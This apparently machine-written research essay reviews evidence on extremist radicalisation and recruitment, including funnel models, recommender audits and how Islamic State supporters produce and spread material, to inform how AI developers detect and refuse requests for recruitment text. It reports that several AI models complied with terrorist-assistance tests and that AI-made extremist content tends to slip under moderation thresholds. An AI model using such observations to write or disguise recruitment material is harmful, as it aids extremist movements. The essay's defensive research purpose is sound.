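# What research on extremist recruitment implies for detecting and refusing AI-written recruitment material

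## The question and the terms it uses

Extremist movements win followers partly through speeches, videos, songs and online conversation. Researchers have studied this for about two decades, focusing mostly on al-Qaeda, Islamic State and groups linked to them. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, anyone with an internet connection has been able to ask an AI system for persuasive text.

Suppose a user asks an AI system for a message recruiting a particular kind of young person to an extremist group. The company that built the system has to decide beforehand which such requests to refuse and what signs of them to look for. It would like to base this decision on evidence, but most evidence on recruitment predates the technology. For example, Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) reviewed 53 studies in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*,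 but their search ended in August 2020.

People who work on AI safety already draw on that older research, or a condensed version of it. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), an account of a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI held alongside the UN General Assembly, states that AI-made propaganda "can lead to radicalization and recruitment". In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) urge developers to base their safety tests on evidence about each kind of extremist. But propaganda, radicalisation and recruitment are different things, and how one leads to another matters.

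### Extremism, radicalisation and recruitment

An extremist movement believes that its own group cannot succeed without hostile action against an out-group. This definition follows J. M. Berger's *Extremism* (2018). The out-group is whoever the movement counts as "them", and hostile action ranges from verbal attacks and discrimination to genocide. The movement must see the need for such action as unconditional. Under this definition, a person who demands the arrest of all of a religion's adherents is an extremist, but disapproving of the religion because of its tenets does not make someone one. A violent extremist movement endorses or uses violence. Berger grants that intent is sometimes hard to establish and that grey areas remain.

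The term "jihadist movements" refers to the Sunni militant current of al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their affiliates. It does not cover Muslims in general, and Berger notes that most broad identities are not extremist. It also does not cover all Islamists, who want Islam to shape law and government. An Islamist party that competes in elections and rejects violence is not jihadist. In *Anatomy of Extremism* (2026), Berger separates a movement from the population it claims to represent, which for al-Qaeda is Sunni Muslims. A movement and that population can be enemies, as when Islamic State massacred Sunnis who opposed its control of parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s.

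Radicalisation is the process of coming to hold extremist beliefs or to act on them. Neumann (2013), in *The trouble with radicalization*, traced the main disputes over the word to whether writers mean a change in belief (cognitive radicalisation) or a change in conduct (behavioural radicalisation). A student who comes to think that bombing civilians is justified, but does nothing about it, has radicalised only in the cognitive sense. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, wrote that "arguably less than 1%" of people with radical attitudes ever engage in radical behaviour.

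Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko's two-pyramid model has one pyramid for opinions and another for actions, each narrowing towards the top. In a sample where 5% of people justify terrorism, far fewer will feel a personal duty to carry it out, and most of those will never do so. In this model, people can enter the action pyramid without first climbing the opinion pyramid. *Radicalization revisited* goes further and argues that experience of violence more often comes before an extremist ideology than after it.

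Researchers also define "behaviour" differently, which matters when comparing their figures. The 2022 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues counts actual involvement in radical violence. *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* (2023) also counts spreading propaganda, raising funds and recruiting. Posting an AI-written appeal on a movement's behalf therefore counts as behaviour under the 2023 definition but not under the 2022 one.

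Recruitment means bringing a person into a movement's activity. The European Union's definition is narrower: it requires someone to solicit the person to take part in a terrorist offence or to join a group for that purpose. Much of the research does not fit that definition. In *Research Perspectives on Online Radicalisation*, Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai (2017) divide many theories of radicalisation into top-down accounts, where a recruiter or preacher starts the change, and bottom-up accounts, where a circle of friends explores an ideology together. They find theories that avoid a strict division more convincing. It is therefore safer to count as recruitment whatever brings a person in, whether a recruiter, friends or the person's own search. A young man who follows his brother into a group without caring much for its doctrine has been recruited but has undergone hardly any cognitive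 radicalisation.

Recruitment material is one form of propaganda. *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda* (2025) describes propaganda as promoting a simplistic view of the world to change how an audience thinks and feels, and to encourage action that serves the propagandist. A propaganda video is also recruitment material if it is meant to move its viewers towards joining or supporting the group, but not if it is meant only to frighten a foreign government.

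Tailoring means fitting material to the people who receive it. A group may tailor material to a broad audience, such as German speakers, or to a person whose traits it knows, or it may adjust what it says at each turn of a conversation. Targeting means choosing who receives the material. A group that sends the same leaflet to every student at a university is targeting those students without tailoring the leaflet to each of them.

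### Language models and their safeguards

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, and chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. In training, the model learns statistical patterns from an enormous collection of documents, and it answers a request with text that those patterns make likely. Some of the documents are extremist. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found about one extremist document in every 2,000 in a sample of training data. The paper describes this figure as a lower bound, and as imprecise because so few extremist documents were found.

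A model refuses when it declines a request and complies when it fulfils it. In a test made up of harmful requests, a model fails by complying. Three in five models failed such a test run by Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to help a teacher explain to a class how Islamic State's videos work.

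A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, such as extremist or not. Developers can run one on users' requests or a model's answers, and social media companies can run one on posts, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Refusal prevents a model from writing a text, but a classifier can also find texts that already exist.

Both safeguards are easiest to maintain while the model stays on its developer's own computers. An open-weight model is one the developer has published as a file, which anyone with enough computing power can run and alter. The developer cannot recall it or see what people ask of it. "Open-source" is a stricter label. According to the glossary in *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a brief from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an open-source model should also come with transparency about its training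 data and source code.

### The argument in four premises

A developer who wants recruitment research to guide these safeguards relies on an argument that rarely appears in full. It has four premises:

1. Recruitment research shows where persuasive material is made and where it has its effect.
2. Language models change the cost or quality of something at one of those points.
3. That point limits recruitment, so the change matters.
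4. Developers can recognise the requests concerned without blocking too much legitimate work.

The conclusion is that detection and refusal should follow the research findings. Premises 2, 3 and 4 must all be true of the same point in recruitment. If models make posters easier to produce, but the number of trusted friends who can bring someone in is what limits recruitment, then both claims are true but together they don't support the conclusion.

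The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because a company doesn't need research on recruitment to refuse to write for Islamic State. It can refuse because the law forbids such work or because it wants no part in it. Research could help the company decide which of the many less obvious requests deserve scrutiny and what a classifier should check for.

Premise 1 would be in doubt if researchers had studied how material is produced but not how audiences respond to it. Counting a group's videos and the accounts that shared them does not show whether anybody changed their mind. Cottee and Cunliffe (2018) observed in *Watching ISIS* that work on jihadist propaganda had concentrated on production, content and dissemination and had largely neglected the audience. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai relay a related warning that the availability of a message does not necessarily equal its reach.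 The premise would also be in doubt if findings differed too much between movements for anyone to generalise from them.

The second premise concerns uplift, meaning what a model adds beyond what a person could have got without it in similar time. The premise would be false if movements already had as much good material as they could use and the models' text was no more persuasive than what a sympathiser can write in an evening. The OSCE brief judges that generative AI makes it easier to tailor propaganda and recruitment to specific groups, quickly and at scale, but that this use had been "relatively limited" by the end of 2025. Limited use does not refute the premise, since use can grow. Years of easy access with no visible change in what movements produce, or in the resources they spend on it, would be stronger evidence against it.

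A group that can send a hundred times as many messages, but still has only five members able to meet newcomers and vouch for them, may gain hardly any more recruits. Evidence that real groups are like this would count against premise 3, as would evidence that the number of joiners stayed flat while the supply of material rose. The National Institute of Justice's *The Role of Social Media in the Evolution of Al-Qaeda-Inspired Terrorism* (2017), which summarises a study of American terrorist networks, offers some support for this objection. It reports that watching extremist videos and chatting with Islamic State contacts online is not sufficient to make someone join, and that reinforcement from a group matters. But material can be insufficient on its own and still be what limits recruitment. A test of the premise would be whether people who had the friends but lacked the material joined less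 often than people who had both.

Any large class of requests that look the same but have different purposes would count against premise 4. For example, a novelist, a police trainer and a recruiter may all want a speech for a charismatic militant. The premise would also be weaker if extremists' requests and the resulting texts looked harmless. Czerwinsky and Macdonald report that AI-generated extremist content tends to fall below the thresholds of moderation systems, many of which look for obvious names, slogans or direct incitement. How much over-refusal is "too much" is partly a value judgement, so error rates alone cannot settle it.

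### Kinds of evidence, and the missing experiment

Court files, and the databases that researchers build from them and from press reports, can record whom a convicted person met, what that person watched and sometimes the order in which these things happened. They cover people who acted and were caught by the police. To learn what sets these people apart, researchers need a comparison group. One study in the 2022 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues compared convicted terrorists with respondents to a general population survey, and another compared violent radicals with non-violent ones.

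Interviews get closer to motives, but they depend on memory and self-knowledge. The same review describes interviews with dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders, who believed the media had little effect on their own attitudes but a considerable effect on other people's. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. It makes it hard to take a prisoner's word that propaganda did not influence him, though he may be right.

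Platform data, such as posts, shares and networks of followers, are plentiful but describe material better than they describe people. Wolfowicz and colleagues excluded studies whose unit of analysis was a piece of content or a network, because such studies cannot show effects on individuals. The opening part of Czerwinsky and Macdonald's VOX-Pol series, *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), contrasts studies of extremists' documented use of AI with studies that start from a tool's features and extrapolate to what extremists might do with it. Extrapolation can show that a use is possible, but not that anyone has adopted it.

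Surveys make up much of the rest. Most measure exposure and attitudes at a single moment, so they cannot show whether radical content changed people or whether people with radical views sought it out. Only two studies in the 2022 review followed their subjects over time. Braddock (2019) reports that about 7% of the articles in nine leading terrorism journals between 2007 and 2016 contained inferential analyses linking some variable to a terrorism-related outcome. The others might describe a phenomenon well, but that is not enough to identify its causes.

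In a true experiment, as Braddock (2020) explains, the researcher assigns participants to conditions at random, so that chance alone decides who sees, for instance, white nationalist propaganda. The 2022 review found four experiments on media and radicalisation. Three used milder substitutes: violent or neutral political messages, positive or negative news stories, and clips from action films and protest coverage. One showed participants an Islamic State propaganda video, about six minutes long. Across 12 samples and 3,196 people, a single exposure shifted radical attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.19. This result is compatible with either no effect or a small one. None of the four experiments measured whether participants joined any group.

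Researchers cannot run an experiment to test whether recruitment attempts cause people to join extremist groups, because they would have to expose randomly chosen young people to a genuine attempt and count who joined. A positive result would be the very harm under study, to the participants and perhaps to their victims. Informed consent would not solve the problem, because participants would have to know that the recruiter was an experimenter, and the attempt would then no longer be genuine. Maura Conway, who studies online extremism at Dublin City University, finds that consent and concealment already pose difficulties for researchers who only collect data incognito. Cottee and Cunliffe only asked young adults to respond to clips from Islamic State videos in an online pilot survey, yet they met ethical, legal and practical restrictions at every stage, which they say compromised the results.

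Even without the ethical problems, an experiment on whether recruitment material leads people to join would need a very large sample. If one young person in 10,000 would ordinarily join and the material doubled that rate, each group would need roughly 235,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Experimenters therefore measure what people think after a short exposure, or test persuasion on harmless topics, and any conclusion about joining has to rest on argument.

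## The recruitment funnel and how well it describes joining

In a recruitment funnel, many people see mild material, fewer go on to harsher material, and very few join a movement or act for it. The narrowing by itself is little evidence that the material led people to join. For example, more people read about chess than play in tournaments, and a chart of the two groups would look like a funnel even if every tournament player had learned from a parent and never read about chess.

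People who use the funnel model usually mean more than its shape, and they may be making up to three claims: that people pass through the stages in a fixed order, that reaching one stage makes a person more likely to reach the next, and that someone or something, such as a recruiter or a platform's recommendation system, moves people along. People could pass through the stages in order without one stage leading to the next. For example, if mild videos vastly outnumber violent ones, most people who see both will see a mild one first. Mild videos could also make viewers more likely to watch violent ones without anyone or anything steering them there.

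The effect of an intervention depends on which claims are true. If people merely tend to see mild material first, interest in it is a warning sign, possibly a very weak one, but removing the material would stop nobody from joining. Removing it helps only if the causal claim is true. If the steering claim is also true, an intervention could also catch the recruiter or redesign the system that does the steering.

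### Staircases and pyramids

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam proposed one of the best-known stage models, a staircase that narrows as it rises. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes its six floors. People on the ground floor feel unjustly treated. On the first floor they look for ways to put this right, and on the second they turn their anger on whoever they blame. On the third they come to see terrorism as morally justified, on the fourth they join a terrorist group, and on the fifth they learn to see enemy civilians as less than human and therefore as legitimate targets. This is the strictest form of the claim that the stages come in order, because in this model nobody can skip a floor or take the floors in a different order.

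Other stage models followed a similar pattern. Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, analysts at the New York Police Department, derived four stages from eleven jihadist plots. Quintan Wiktorowicz identified four different stages after studying al-Muhajiroun, a British activist group. Reviewers disagree about which theories are stage models. McCauley and Moskalenko count Wiktorowicz's as one, while Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai list it among the theories without a sequence and find it more convincing for that reason.

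McCauley and Moskalenko mainly object that the staircase treats the move from the third floor to the fourth as just another step, when nearly everyone stops there. In polls they cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, whereas McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds of people are involved in jihadist action.

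Each of their own two pyramids has four levels. The opinion pyramid runs from people who do not care about the cause, through sympathisers and those who justify violence, to those who feel personally obliged to use it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and some act without radical opinions, perhaps for revenge or status, to escape personal problems, or out of love for someone already involved. Marc Sageman's case histories include people who took up a militant ideology only after relatives or friends had brought them into a group, which reverses the order of the staircase. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had supported jihad online for months but did not act on his opinions until Jordanian intelligence sent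 him to Pakistan.

The pyramids fit these cases better partly because they let people start anywhere and skip levels, so hardly any life story could contradict them. A single person who joins before believing is enough to contradict the staircase. The pyramids are a useful warning against inferring people's actions from their opinions, but they don't predict who will move between levels.

### HOPE not hate's study of two accounts

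Campaigners and officials still use the funnel, especially to explain how social media affects the young. A recent and unusually concrete example comes from HOPE not hate, a British organisation that campaigns against the far right. In June 2026 it published a study by Hart and Wray (2026), *Digital Trapdoors*, which followed the real accounts of a 17-year-old man and a 22-year-old woman on X, Instagram and TikTok. A small team of young researchers helped to catalogue what appeared there. The sample came to 11,042 posts, comments and replies. (The annex also gives the figure as 11,402, but its table adds up to the lower one.)

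Hart and Wray divide the funnel into three stages. At the "hook", a post includes a simple question such as "Agree?" or "Thoughts?", and users who answer signal to the platform that they want more of the same. At the "mask", posts present the ideology through irony for young men, or through pictures of a contented domestic life for young women, so that their makers can claim it is only a joke or a lifestyle. At the "pivot", posts recast the same themes as a battle, presenting home cooking as resistance to feminism and worries about immigration as proof of a conspiracy.

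The study's statistics cover only the hook. Hart and Wray define "engagement bait" as wording that forces interaction to manipulate recommendation systems. They found it with a program that searches text for set patterns.

| Platform | Items in sample | Items with engagement bait | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 647 | 115 | 17.7% |
| X | 5,868 | 680 | 11.6% |
| TikTok | 4,527 | 478 | 10.5% |

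A search pattern for "Agree?" matches posts about migrants and posts about football, whatever their writers intended. The table therefore shows how often certain phrases occurred in these feeds, and the share of extremist posts could be higher or lower. Hart and Wray illustrate the mask and the pivot with quotations but give no counts for them. They also ran a program that scores how positive a text sounds, and engagement bait scored 0.178 against 0.029 for other posts. These scores are evidence of a friendly tone, but Hart and Wray also take them as evidence that the tone lowers young people's defences, which nobody measured.

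The margins of error are less than one percentage point for X and TikTok, but they are valid only if each item is an independent draw from a larger pool. The thousands of posts come from two people's feeds, so they are evidence about only those two people. The two also differ in age and presumably in much else, so the study cannot show that gender explains the contrast between an aggressive pathway for men and a soft one for women.

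Two accounts can show that posts calling migrants "invaders" appear in the ordinary feeds of at least some 17-year-olds, and the quotations record what those posts look like. The accounts could also suggest patterns for a larger study to test, but they cannot show how common the experience is. The report also doesn't show that either person met the stages in order. Its account of the women's pathway moves from one creator to another with phrases like "you might then see", which describe a possible route.

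The data did not cover either person's beliefs, or joining. Much of the material at the pivot, such as advice to teach daughters to obey their husbands, would not count as extremist under Berger's definition, which requires hostile action against an out-group. The bottom of this funnel is therefore still far from recruitment. The hook is also evidence against a large uplift from AI at this stage, since people can easily write "Agree?" without a language model.

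The foreword to *Digital Trapdoors* describes a case of actual recruitment that looks rather different from the funnel. Lee, a 16-year-old with a prior interest in racist content, contacted a man on Instagram who claimed to lead a Nazi group called The British Hand. After answering a few simple questions, he joined its Telegram chat, and within weeks the police had arrested him. He had moved from milder to harsher material during the pandemic lockdown, and the group then drew him further in, but he made the approach himself.

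### Whether recommendations lead viewers or viewers seek the material

Hart and Wray write that after a user's first engagement "the platform's algorithm takes over". Researchers have spent years testing versions of this claim that software steers users. They use audits, which record what a recommendation system offers different users.

*Digital Trapdoors* builds on one such audit from Dublin City University. In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) used ten blank smartphones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts, each with an account for an invented user. According to VOX-Pol's summary, two accounts on each platform represented boys aged 16 and 18 who looked for typical male interests such as sport and video games, two represented boys of the same ages who looked for anti-feminist content, and one was a control that sought nothing in particular. The Irish news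 site The Journal reports that every account identified as male received male supremacist, anti-feminist or other extremist content within 23 minutes, whether or not it had sought it. Once an account watched this content, the amount rose quickly, and after 400 videos, or two to three hours, it made up the vast majority of recommendations.

These results count against the idea that only people who go looking for such material see it. The results after the first 23 minutes are harder to interpret because the researchers' accounts played the videos they were shown. A boy who swiped past the same videos would have given the system a different signal. The audit shows that the feed responds strongly to interest, but it didn't measure how often real boys show that interest.

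Research on YouTube is older and more extensive, but its findings conflict on this question. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tracked commenters to see whether they moved between channels. They processed more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. The most extreme channels were the "Alt-right", which promote white supremacist ideas. Two groups were milder: the "Alt-lite", which disowns those ideas but often entertains them, and the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ.

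About 12% of the people who had commented only on the milder channels in 2017, and whom the researchers could still trace, commented on Alt-right videos the next year. Most of them did so only once or twice. The rate for people who had commented only on large media channels was roughly 5%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues consider this strong evidence of radicalisation on YouTube. But they tracked movement only from milder channels to the Alt-right, not the reverse, and they say their work gives little insight into why people moved.

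They simulated a visitor who clicked on YouTube's recommendations at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following recommended channels for five steps, the visitor found an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With recommended videos, the rate was about once in 2,000. The simulated visitor had no viewing history, but YouTube adapts its recommendations to each user, so the real rates may have been quite different.

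Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to study what people watched. Far-right videos did not become more common as a viewing session went on, which they should have done if recommendations were drawing viewers towards the far right. Another YouTube video came immediately before 36% of far-right views, compared with 40% for mainstream left-leaning videos. A further 41% of far-right views came from external websites and 8% from the YouTube homepage. The homepage also displays recommendations, so the share of far-right views that could be due to the recommender is somewhat larger than 36%.

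Unlike the comment data, these records can be used to compare movement in both directions. In an average month, 2% of people who mainly watched "anti-woke" channels (a category that overlaps with Horta Ribeiro's milder groups) switched to mainly watching far-right ones, while 6% of far-right viewers switched the other way. The anti-woke audience was larger by the end of the period, so the numbers of people moving in each direction may have been closer than these rates. Even so, a funnel describes this pattern poorly, because viewers moved from far-right to anti-woke channels at three times the rate that they moved the other way.

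Browsing records reveal what people clicked on but not what they saw and ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded both. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log their viewing and the recommendations next to each video. The researchers also gave a precise meaning to the "rabbit hole", the popular name for a series of recommendations that leads a viewer into ever more extreme material. They applied four conditions one after another:

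- The viewer followed a recommendation to a video from an "alternative" or extremist channel (7.3% of participants did so at least once).
- The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one (5.4%).
- The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel (4.7%).
- The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type (3.0%).

For extremist channels alone, the final figure was 1.0%. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for about 85% of views of such channels, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. Heavy viewers tended to have expressed hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier. This suggests an audience that seeks out the material. Chen and colleagues note that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content, and that some participants may have developed their resentments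 and subscribed before then. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), which reports experiments on YouTube, adds that a viewer who now subscribes to an extremist channel may have first found it through a recommendation.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the recommender's effect by comparing real viewers with automated accounts that followed its recommendations. For each of 125 viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that history. One then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than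 the real viewers, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few persisted on the homepage.

This experiment is the best evidence in the dispute, and it favours the view that viewers seek the material. However, recommendations that are less extreme than a devoted far-right viewer's own choices can still be extreme, and those choices may themselves reflect years of earlier recommendations. For someone with a centrist history, the differences were small in either direction. The experiment did not follow a 15-year-old with a new account and no settled tastes, the kind of viewer parents and policymakers worry about.

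Some of the disagreement is about what "pathway" means. A *Systematic review* of research on YouTube reports that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in "facilitating pathways" to extremist content. In one of them, users could get from a video against extremism to an extremist one in two clicks. That shows a path exists, which is compatible with the browsing data showing that few people take it. Results from automated accounts also vary less than the headlines about them. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that accounts trained on very right-wing videos received more extreme suggestions as they followed the recommendations, but the average moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

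It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a teenager on TikTok. The large studies of real viewers cover Americans on desktop computers, where a person picks from a list of suggestions. A short-video feed plays the next video automatically, so almost everything a user watches is a recommendation and researchers have far fewer choices to observe. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) also found that earlier audit results were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time. Most audits concern the American far right. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) instead examined religiously intolerant videos in Arabic, but there is still little evidence of this kind on jihadist material.

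### What the histories of recruits leave out

Even if every viewer had found extremist videos by searching rather than through recommendations, the videos might still cause people to join. The usual evidence for this, that so many recruits had watched them, is weak, as an example with invented numbers shows.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million young people, 1 million have seen extremist videos. One hundred of the 10 million join a violent movement, and 90 of them had seen the videos.

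| | Joined | Did not join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the videos | 90 | 999,910 | 1,000,000 |
| Did not see them | 10 | 8,999,990 | 9,000,000 |

Of the hundred recruits, 90% watched the videos, but the chance that a viewer becomes a recruit is 9 in 100,000. A researcher who interviews the recruits will find only the first figure, and may well conclude that watching leads to joining. A company that treated every viewer as a future recruit would be wrong about 99,991 of every 100,000.

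Viewers are 81 times as likely to join as non-viewers, of whom only 10 in 9 million join. This difference could arise even if the videos had no effect. Suppose that 100,000 of the young people were already drawn to the movement, perhaps through friends, and that 90,000 of them sought out the videos. The other 910,000 viewers were just curious or came across a clip by accident. If one in every thousand of the 100,000 joins, whether or not they watch anything, and nobody else does, then 90 viewers and 10 non-viewers join, as in the table.

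At the other extreme, viewers might have joined at the non-viewers' rate if the videos had never existed. About one of them would then have joined, and the videos would be responsible for the other 89. The table is consistent with both extremes and everything in between. A researcher needs to know what viewers were like before they watched to choose among these possibilities.

A researcher who interviews only recruits is in an even worse position, because the interviews supply only the "Joined" column of the table. If 9 million of the 10 million young people had seen the videos, 90% of recruits would be viewers even if viewing and joining were unrelated. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' data, about 40% of people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels, but only about 12% of those tracked from the milder channels in 2017 went on to the Alt-right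 the following year. Someone who saw only the 40% figure would think this move was much more common than it was.

Studying only recruits also makes stage models look better than they are. All eleven cases behind the New York police model ended in a plot, so they excluded people who went through the early stages and then lost interest, and the much larger number who had a personal crisis and turned to something else. Any common experience that recruits happen to share, such as a search for identity, can then look like a step toward violence.

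Comparisons with people who did not turn to violence are rare, but McCauley and Moskalenko describe a good one from 2010. Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims from the same countries who held radical views but were not violent. Feelings of exclusion, distrust of government, hatred of Western foreign policy and identity crises were common in both groups, so none of these explains why only one group turned to violence. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have attended university, held a job and taken part in political protest. Those who became violent often had a circle of peers in which violence brought status.

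Few studies make the equivalent comparison for social media. *Youth and Violent Extremism on Social Media*, a UNESCO-commissioned review of more than 550 studies of social media and radicalisation, found that very few of them examined how recruitment strategies affect young people, according to The Communication Initiative's summary. The review found some evidence that extremist material reinforces the commitment of a partly self-selected audience. If so, the material may matter most to people who are already interested, and the size of the audience at the top of the funnel is a poor predictor of how many will join.

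## Who makes extremist material and where it spreads

A video can't strengthen anyone's commitment to a movement until someone makes it and gets it to a viewer. Different people often do these tasks, and a language model could help with some more than others. Production means making the original text, sound or film. Editing means adapting it, for instance by translating it or cutting a long film into clips. Hosting means storing the file where people can open it, and distribution means bringing the file or a link to an audience.

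Islamic State is the best-documented case. Ayad (2026), in *Coordinating Through Chaos*, analysed 500 accounts, channels and websites that supported the group over a month in the winter of 2025–26. The table gives examples of each job, mostly from that study.

| Job | Who does it for Islamic State | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Official media offices; supporters' own outlets | The official weekly newsletter, *al-Naba* |
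| Editing | Mostly supporters | Bengali subtitles on more than 389 old official videos |
| Hosting | File-sharing sites, social media and messaging services, usually against their own rules | Google Drive, YouTube, Telegram |
| Distribution | Supporters' accounts and channels; platforms' recommendation systems | A WhatsApp channel with more than 5,000 subscribers |

Hosting extremist material is different from distributing it. For *Disrupting Daesh*, Maura Conway and her colleagues followed links to Islamic State's new releases on sample days in early 2017. The links led to 39 outside sites and one server that Islamic State ran. YouTube and a few other sites recommended similar content, but the rest of the pages held a file and no onward links, so visitors needed someone to send them a link to the next release.

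On the messaging service Telegram, supporters can use a single channel to store large files and announce them to subscribers. According to *Mapping Terrorist Exploitation*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, Islamic State moved its entire distribution system to Telegram at the end of 2015.

### From an official newsletter to a Facebook feed

*Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State* (Ayad, 2025) traces how an article from the newsletter *al-Naba* spread to Facebook. In January 2025, while fires were burning in Los Angeles, the article presented them as retribution for the deaths in Gaza and called for arson attacks. *Al-Naba* normally reaches supporters through Telegram, where new channels open every Thursday to distribute it. A supporters' group then translated the article into English, redesigned it to look like a blog post and put it on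 Facebook, where users shared it 779 times. Ayad gives the group an invented name, the "Scorched Earth Foundation", to avoid advertising it.

The media office wrote the article, and supporters translated and redesigned it. The office did not need to know that the supporters' group existed. Ayad defines unofficial outlets as ones with no link to the extremist organization's central media apparatus. A language model can do the translation in seconds.

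Videos spread in a similar way. A Telegram channel with its own logo hosted the subtitled videos in the table, and a Bengali-language Facebook account promoted the channel in its posts. One Bengali-speaking supporter with more than 13,000 Facebook followers posted eight snippets of official videos there and got 359,000 views in a month.

View and subscriber counts don't show how many people support the material, because one person can view a post several times, and can do so without agreeing with it. The largest Telegram channel in Ayad's sample had more than 286,000 subscribers, but it had documented the life of a married Muslim couple before a pro-Islamic State news outlet took it over in October 2025. Most of the subscribers may have signed up for the earlier content.

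Ayad's sample also has limits. It favours active and well-connected supporters, because the researchers found Facebook accounts by searching for keywords and then looking at who engaged with the results. They stopped at 350 accounts, so that number can't be used to estimate how many exist. The sample is much better evidence of how material spreads than of how much there is.

### How much supporters now make themselves

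Supporters already did much of the distribution a decade ago. J. M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan's 2015 census estimated that between 46,000 and 90,000 Twitter accounts supported Islamic State in the last months of 2014. Conway and her colleagues describe communities made up of a few people living under the group's rule, more who wanted to travel there, and still more enthusiasts with no formal tie to any jihadist group. Because the census counted accounts rather than videos and their makers, it can serve as a baseline for distribution but not for production.

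Newer evidence covers the people who make or remake the material. In early 2025 Ayad listed 93 unofficial outlets supporting Islamic State, working in more than 20 languages. About 60% had produced something new in the previous six months. Around 47 had a single operator, 21 had two or three, and 25 had four or five. Some of these people run more than one outlet, so there may be fewer producers than these figures suggest.

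Many outlets mainly recycle existing material. Ayad writes that much of their material comes from official media, and describes some as third-rate, with poor graphics or language. They also create original content, which Ayad believes gets past moderation more often than official releases do, though Ayad gives no rates for either.

Other supporters work without a media outlet or a logo. Alessandro Bolpagni and Grazia Ludovica Giardini study their clips in *Create, Share, and Support* (2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research initiative. They define "no-brand" content as material that shows well-known figures or symbols of the jihadist movement but carries no logo from Islamic State or a pro-Islamic State media organisation. The study covers clips made with CapCut, a video-editing app from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that had more than 700 million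 monthly users in 2026. Supporters edit the clips in CapCut and post them mainly on TikTok, though they also share clips inside CapCut.

The researchers chose clips that supported Islamic State, so their work shows how supporters use the app, not how common such clips are among everything made with it. Bolpagni and Giardini write that no-brand content is particularly effective at catching the attention of the youngest users. That is plausible because the clips follow viral trends, but it does not prove that anyone watched for longer or changed their views.

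In *Mapping the pro-Islamic State (IS) ecosystem on TikTok*, Giardini and Bolpagni monitored the platform daily from January to October 2025. They identified more than 270 accounts that actively shared propaganda and used them to reconstruct a network of over 100,000 users. A connection to one of those accounts is weak evidence of support, because curious people and critics can follow them too.

Supporters make and spread material in the far right as well as in the jihadist movement. In *We are Generation Terror!*, Rose and AC (2021) examined ten far-right youth groups in Western Europe for the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation at King's College London. They argue that discussion of adults grooming children online has hidden how often young people recruit one another. A 16-year-old in Newcastle founded a neo-Nazi group, made propaganda, handed out flyers and tried to recruit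 people his age. Another 16-year-old led the British branch of the Feuerkrieg Division, oversaw recruitment and made propaganda.

Several groups kept relatively mild posts on Instagram and TikTok and used those accounts to direct followers to harsher content on Telegram. This fits the funnel model's claim that users are steered toward more extreme material, though here the groups themselves did the steering. Most of the groups also met offline, for martial arts or community service.

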